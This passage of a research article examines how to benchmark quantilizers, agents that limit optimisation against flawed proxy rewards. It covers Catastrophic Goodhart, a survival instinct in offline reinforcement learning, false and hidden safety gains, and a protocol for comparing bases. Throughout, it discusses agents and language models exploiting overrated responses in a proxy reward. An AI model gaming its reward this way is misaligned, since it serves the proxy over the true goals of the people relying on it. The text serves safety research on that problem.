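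The researchers' own method gives no weight to responses below a cutoff and more weight to those further above it. It closely resembles a quantilizer, which weights everything above its cutoff equally. On GSM8K, it turned the 5.6% loss with the weakest reward model into a 0.9% gain. It gained 12.4% with the largest reward model, slightly less than best-of-n. These results use the best setting for each case. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also reports that best-of-n accuracy on GSM8K rises and then falls as n grows, and that a cautious correction to the scores lets accuracy keep improving.

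### Rare but enormous errors

The proxy's largest errors can matter more than its average error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. It compares light-tailed errors, where extreme values are very rare, with heavy-tailed errors, where they are much more common. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with arbitrarily little KL divergence from the base. It does so by producing enormously overrated responses on a tiny fraction of attempts, so its true reward may be no higher than the base's.

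Kwa and colleagues also analyse an agent that picks at random among responses whose proxy reward is above a threshold. This is a quantilizer whose q shrinks as the threshold rises. Suppose the proxy's error is independent of the true reward. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true reward, the agent's average true reward approaches the base's average as the threshold rises, because nearly every response with an extreme proxy reward has an extreme error and is no better than usual. If the error has a sufficiently light tail and the true reward has no upper limit, the agent's average true reward instead grows without limit.

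In the heavy-tailed case, strong selection wastes effort but doesn't make the agent worse than its base. When errors are independent of true reward, a better response is always at least as likely to pass the threshold as a worse one. Selection can reduce true reward only when overrated responses also tend to be worse than average, as exploits usually are. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real errors probably aren't independent.

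They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat were approximately normal, which suggests light-tailed errors, while one test on random text was ambiguous. Samples of this size provide little information about responses that occur once in a million attempts, so they also searched directly for high-scoring text. Their best result scored only about 1.9 points above the language model's average, and its probability under that model was about 1 in 10⁵⁸². A maximiser with a similar search method could find such text, but a quantilizer that samples from the model would in practice never produce it.

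## How can a flawed base hide or manufacture a safety gain?

Quantilizers would look safe at every q if a benchmark's only exploit were as improbable under the base as the high-scoring text that Kwa and colleagues found. This would be a false gain, meaning apparent safety that does not come from limiting selection. A hidden gain is the opposite error, in which limiting selection would make an agent safer but a fault in the base or elsewhere in the experiment hides the improvement.

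### The base contains no exploits

The human demonstrations in the four-base example contain no exploits, and the 0.1-quantilizer built on them beats the proxy maximiser by 18 points. A support maximiser, an agent that always takes the highest-scoring behaviour in the base, would also beat the proxy maximiser by 18 points. The support maximiser is a quantilizer with q close to zero, so it selects as strongly as the base allows.

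Comparison with the support maximiser divides the quantilizer's gain over the maximiser into two parts. One part comes from sampling among the top fraction instead of always taking the top item. The other comes from staying within the base, which any agent could do.

| Base | True reward of support maximiser | Gain from limiting selection | Gain from staying within the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations | 8 | 0 | 18.0 |
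| Random policy | −10 | 10.5 | 0 |
| Cloned policy | −10 | 15.3 | 0 |
| Language model | −10 | 9.0 | 0 |

Staying within the human demonstrations does protect against harm, but this result is not evidence for choosing q = 0.1 over any smaller value. An experimenter who reported only the 18 points would attribute them to quantilizing.

In the language-model row, limiting selection accounts for the whole gain over the maximiser, but the imitator scores 4.2 points more than the quantilizer. A benchmark should therefore report both the imitator and the support maximiser.

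### The sample may have missed the exploits

People whose recordings contain no exploits may still exploit sometimes. If a fraction p of all attempts are exploits, N independent attempts contain none with probability (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/N.

Dividing by q gives the highest plausible exploit share for a quantilizer that samples from the players' full range of behaviour. The next table applies this calculation to the datasets Carey used, with q = 0.01. It assumes that an inspection of the recordings found no exploits, though Carey does not report such a result.

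| Task | Recordings | Highest plausible p | Recordings kept at q = 0.01 | Highest plausible exploit share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video Pinball-RR | 380 | 0.79% | 4 | 79% |
| Mountain Car-RR | 901 | 0.33% | 9 | 33% |
| Hopper-RR | 3,835 | 0.08% | 38 | 8% |

The last column is 3 divided by the number of recordings the quantilizer keeps, so to limit the exploit share to 10%, the experimenter needs enough data to keep about 30 recordings. At q = 0.01, that takes 3,000 recordings with no exploit among them. A single exploit in the 380 pinball games would raise the highest plausible p to about 1.25%, and the 0.01-quantilizer could then exploit every time.

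Even these limits are too optimistic if each player either knows the trick or doesn't, because the number of players then matters more than the number of recordings. Two people made the Hopper recordings. If neither used the trick, the share of people who do could still be as high as 78% at the same confidence level.

With a pass/fail proxy and the proportional rule for ties, only the passing attempts need checking. If 300 of them contain no exploit, the exploit share is at most about 1%, and lowering q does not raise this limit.

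Sampling is much easier when the base is a program. An experimenter can run a random policy, a clone or a language model 30,000 times and, if none of the runs contains an exploit, put an upper bound of 1% on the exploit share at q = 0.01. The experimenter needs an automatic way to detect exploits, and a bound measured on a clone doesn't apply to the people it imitates.

### The base is too incompetent to exploit

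In the four-base example, the random policy's quantilizer beats the maximiser by 10.5 points. An agent that always fails gets a true reward of 0, which beats the maximiser by 10 points and so matches 95% of the quantilizer's apparent safety benefit.

Exploit shares can mislead in the same way. A quantilizer with a random policy as its base may exploit on only 0.01% of attempts but also succeed honestly on only 0.01%, which is one exploit for every honest success. Reporting the number of exploits per honest success would make this clear.

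The clones' incompetence may also have affected Carey's pinball result. A player has to nudge the table repeatedly to keep the ball between the upper bumpers. Kanervisto and colleagues' clones of similar recordings scored no better than random button presses, so Carey's clones may have lacked the skill to perform the trick.

A task-success floor guards against this error. Before the experiment, the experimenter sets a minimum true reward, such as half of what an agent trained on the true reward achieves, and makes safety claims only for quantilizers that reach it. The floor should be checked at every q tested. With a floor of 4 in the four-base example, the random policy's quantilizer fails at q = 0.1, with a true reward of 0.5, but passes at q = 0.01, with 4.9.

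### Good behaviour from the wrong reward

Some datasets lead to good behaviour even when the reward is meaningless. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents on recorded attempts and, for many of them, replaced the true reward with zero at every step, a random number between 0 and 1, or the true reward's negative.

The agents used five offline reinforcement learning algorithms rather than quantilization. Most of these algorithms discourage in some way behaviour that the recordings do not cover. The next table gives scores for one of the five, ATAC, on *D4RL* datasets, where 100 is roughly expert performance. Each ATAC score is an average over ten training runs.

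| Recordings | Clone | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random policy | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, medium skill | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, from an agent's training | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker, medium skill | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| HalfCheetah, medium skill | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
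| HalfCheetah, medium and expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

Agents trained on the medium-skill Hopper recordings scored higher with each of the three wrong rewards than with the true one. Hopper's reward includes a bonus for staying upright, so negating the reward should encourage the robot to fall. Yet the agent trained on the negated reward stayed up for an average of 998 of the 1,000 possible steps, compared with 457 in the recordings.

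Li and colleagues attribute this to a combination of cautious algorithms and helpful data. A pessimistic algorithm gives a low value to anything outside the recorded data. Hopper attempts end when the robot falls, so an agent runs out of recorded situations soon after it falls. The algorithm scores this as a bad outcome, so staying upright becomes the best plan whatever the reward is. They call this tendency a survival instinct.

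A small grid containing a key and some lava illustrates the effect. The recordings stop early whenever the agent touches lava, while an agent that reaches the key can stay there forever. A pessimistic agent reaches the key with any of the three wrong rewards. A clone fails because it copies individual moves regardless of whether they lead towards lava.

A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximises the reward it receives while never leaving the support of the data. If every policy that stays within the support performs well under the true reward, the reward used in training hardly matters, but if their performance varies widely, the agent needs an accurate reward to choose among them.

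The failures in the table fit this explanation. Every HalfCheetah attempt lasts 1,000 steps, so survival does not distinguish good attempts from bad ones, and wrong rewards beat cloning by tiny margins at most. On the mixed medium and expert data, they did much worse than cloning. The Hopper recordings from an agent's training include many ways of staying upright, some much slower than others, and the true reward gave a clear advantage there.

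Li and colleagues also tested how much safety comes from removing unsafe data. In 16 simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, they deleted every recorded step with a safety cost and trained ordinary agents on the rest. One of these agents, ATAC, kept its average cost within the limit in nine tasks. For each task, the paper also lists the best of several algorithms designed for safety, and these stayed within the limit in seven. Much of an agent's apparent safety can therefore come from the choice of recordings. But in the four tasks that involved moving in a circle, ATAC's cost was about three to six times the limit, even though its training data contained no unsafe steps.

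The way the main experiment was tuned weakens the case for good behaviour without a correct reward. The researchers tried up to four settings for each combination of algorithm, dataset and reward, and chose the one with the best true score, so the agents trained on wrong rewards had some help from the true reward.

The researchers also deleted the recorded falls from the Hopper and Walker data when they used wrong rewards. The deletion had little effect on ATAC with the medium-skill Hopper data, where it scored 88.1 with the true reward and the falls deleted. With the random-policy data, deleting the falls raised ATAC's true-reward score from 5.6 to 18.8. Most of the apparent advantage of wrong rewards on that dataset therefore came from the deletion.

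An exact quantilizer has no survival instinct, because a reward of zero everywhere makes all attempts tie, and under the proportional rule it then imitates the base. But it can still benefit from a link between length and quality. Suppose half the recorded attempts last 100 steps and half last 200, and each step earns a random reward between 0 and 1. The short attempts total about 50 and the long ones about 100, so a 0.5-quantilizer keeps almost only long attempts. If attempts end when a robot falls, the long attempts are the better half, so the quantilizer improves on the base even though the reward is meaningless.

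An experimenter can test for this effect by running the quantilizer with random proxies, negated proxies and a ranking by length alone. Carey's Hopper task needs this check because its true reward grows with the length of an attempt. The proxy was an average, not a total, so longer attempts did not automatically score higher. But Carey's players may have leaned forward more in longer attempts, so ranking by length could have produced a similar improvement.

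### Choosing tasks where the reward matters

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, independently found that many of the same datasets require little information about the reward. Their main algorithm, Advantage Weighted Regression, is closer to a quantilizer because it imitates the recorded actions but gives more weight to those that led to higher rewards. When the reward is zero everywhere, it reduces to behaviour cloning.

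For each of 17 datasets, they trained agents with the true reward, with zero reward, and with a constant equal to the dataset's average reward. They then calculated how much performance depends on the true reward:

degradation = (true − best uninformative)/(true − worst uninformative),

where the uninformative results are those for zero reward, constant reward and a random policy. Negative values count as zero.

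On the medium-skill Hopper data, the agent scored 1,152 with the true reward and 1,193 with the constant reward, so the degradation was 0%. In a medium-sized maze, where the recorded agent had travelled between random points, the true reward gave 134.6 and the best uninformative result was 44.8, a degradation of 86%. Shin and colleagues kept only the five datasets that met their degradation threshold of about 20%.

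The same test could screen tasks for a quantilizer benchmark. A task with 0% degradation is a poor choice because an agent can perform well on it while ignoring the reward and any flaws in it. A task with high degradation is suitable only if it also has an exploit that the proxy scores too highly.

Later research on learning rewards from human preferences has mostly responded by changing the data. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that *D4RL* cannot properly test how well a method learns a reward, and calls for a new dataset. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) relies mainly on a different set of control tasks to avoid the survival instinct.

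*Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses recordings from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, on the grounds that agents cannot learn these tasks from random or constant rewards. Li and colleagues had found that agents could learn several of them from wrong rewards. In a peg-insertion task, for example, the offline learning algorithm ATAC succeeded 92% of the time with the negated reward and 82% with the true one.

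The difference may be due to how the recordings end. Li and colleagues changed Meta-World so that an attempt ended on success, and their algorithms treated that ending as staying at the goal forever. They note that the original version, where every attempt lasts 500 steps, generally has no such bias. Experimenters therefore have to check the particular recordings for this bias rather than rely on the benchmark's name.

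### The agents use different learning algorithms

Carey's pinball maximiser, Rainbow, learned from 50 million frames of its own play. The quantilizers used the same type of network but trained on about 5 million examples drawn repeatedly from a fixed set of human games, without being able to try new behaviour. The difference in true reward between Rainbow and the quantilizers therefore cannot be due to q alone.

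Changing only the offline algorithm can make a large difference to the score. Li and colleagues trained agents on medium-skill Walker data, using the true reward but removing the recorded falls. ATAC scored 86.4 and CQL scored 2.1. A benchmark that used ATAC for its cautious agent and CQL for its maximiser would show an 84-point gain that had nothing to do with how strongly either agent selected.

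The best control is to give every agent the same algorithm and computing budget and change only q. For example, an experimenter could draw 10,000 attempts from a clone. The quantilizer would return a random attempt from the top 10%, the imitator would return a random attempt from the whole set, and the support maximiser would return the best attempt. All three agents would then have the same skills and the same opportunities to find an exploit.

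A separately trained maximiser can still show whether exploits exist outside the base. An experimenter can study the strength of selection in reinforcement learning by starting every agent from the same clone and varying only the penalty for moving away from it. This tests regularised optimisation, a method related to quantilizing, so it cannot replace the sweep of q.

### What can hide a real gain?

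A quantilizer may do no better than its imitator because the base contains too many exploits, because it contains too little good behaviour, or because the proxy undervalues the good behaviour it does contain. To help tell these apart, the experimenter can build a second quantilizer with the same base and q that selects by the hidden true reward. Its true reward is the most that any proxy could achieve with that base and q.

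For the language model in the four-base example, the ordinary 0.1-quantilizer scores −1, but ranking by true reward raises this to 8. The base has enough good behaviour, but exploits fill half of the top tenth from which the ordinary quantilizer samples. Removing the exploits and scaling up the probabilities of the other outcomes would give the imitator 3.9 and the ordinary quantilizer 8, so the selection gain would change from −4.2 to +4.1. The experimenter should therefore repeat the test with values of q well above p, and also with fewer exploits in the base, as Khalifa and colleagues did for reinforcement learning.

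When the base is a random policy, a better proxy would not help, because even ranking by true reward leaves the quantilizer's score at q = 0.1 almost unchanged. The experimenter needs either a smaller q, if exploits are rare enough, or a more competent base.

The online post *When to use quantilization* describes the favourable case as a "sweet-spot" of actions that are fairly common and much better than imitation. When hidden reward can only be harmful, quantilizing at q = 0.1 improves the guarantee only if it raises proxy reward by more than nine times the base's hidden harm. If the proxy gives everything nearly the same score, imitation has the best guarantee, and a benchmark on that task cannot show a benefit from selection.

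A proxy can also hide a gain by undervaluing good behaviour. Suppose a customer-service model gives quick answers 60% of the time, careful answers 30% of the time and useless answers 10% of the time. Quick answers get a proxy reward of 6 and a true reward of 4. Careful answers get a proxy reward of 5 and a true reward of 9. Useless answers get 0 on both. The imitator's average true reward is 5.1. A 0.5-quantilizer that ranks answers by proxy reward gives only quick answers and averages 4, but it would average 7 if it ranked them by true reward.

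This quantilizer does worse than its base even though its exploit share is zero. It may still be much safer than a maximiser that finds an exploit outside the base. An experimenter who looked only at the selection gain would call the quantilizer a failure, although the poor result comes from how the proxy ranks careful and quick answers.

Training noise can hide a gain of any kind. Li and colleagues tuned PSPI, another pessimistic algorithm, on Hopper data with random rewards. The best setting averaged 101.1 over two runs, but only 58.8 over ten new runs. Part of the drop is expected after choosing the best of several noisy results. The standard error over the ten runs was 9.4, which implies a standard deviation of about 30 points between runs.

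With that much variation and Carey's five runs per agent, the difference between two agents would have a standard error of about 19 points, so a real improvement of 10 points would be undetectable. Reducing the standard error to 5 points would take about 70 runs per agent. Using an imitator trained on equally few recordings makes the comparison fairer but does not reduce this noise.

### A protocol for comparing bases

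A limited literature search found no experiment that ran the same quantilizer over several bases in one environment, though it could easily have missed one. The following procedure would separate the effect of the base from the effect of q.

1. Choose an environment with a measurable true reward and a known exploit that a program can detect. Confirm that a trained maximiser finds the exploit, and that agents trained on zero, random and negated rewards perform much worse than one trained on the true reward.
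2. Build several bases for that environment, such as human recordings, a random policy, a clone of the recordings and a language model. Use the same available actions and the same unit of selection, preferably complete attempts. Report how often each base exploits and how often it succeeds honestly, with confidence limits.
3. Add exploits to each base in known doses by replacing a fixed share of its attempts with stored exploits. The rest of the base then stays the same, whereas training a clone or language model on exploits could change its other behaviour.
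4. Run the quantilizer at q = 1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01 with the same selection procedure each time. Add the support maximiser, the trained maximiser and a quantilizer ranked by true reward.
5. Report the proxy reward, true reward and exploit share of every agent, including those that fall below the task-success floor.

If exploits score highest and the original base contains none, the exploit shares should match this table:

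| Dose of exploits | q = 1 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% | 10% |
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 10% | 100% |
| 5% | 5% | 10% | 50% | 100% |

A large difference from these values would suggest an error in the program or a wrong assumption about the scores. This comparison would have revealed the unexplained results in the corrupt-tile grid. If two bases have the same exploit share and their exploits are equally harmful, any remaining difference in their quantilizers' true rewards comes from the quality of their honest behaviour.

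With 10,000 stored attempts from each simulated base, the experimenter can calculate the results for every dose and every q by re-ranking the same attempts, without collecting more. At q = 0.01, the quantilizer keeps 100 of them, so if none of those is an exploit, the upper confidence limit on the exploit share is about 3%. There will usually be fewer human recordings, so their confidence limits will be wider. Quantilizers built by cloning selected recordings need a new training run for each setting, and about 200 test attempts per agent to distinguish an exploit share of 10% from one of 20%.
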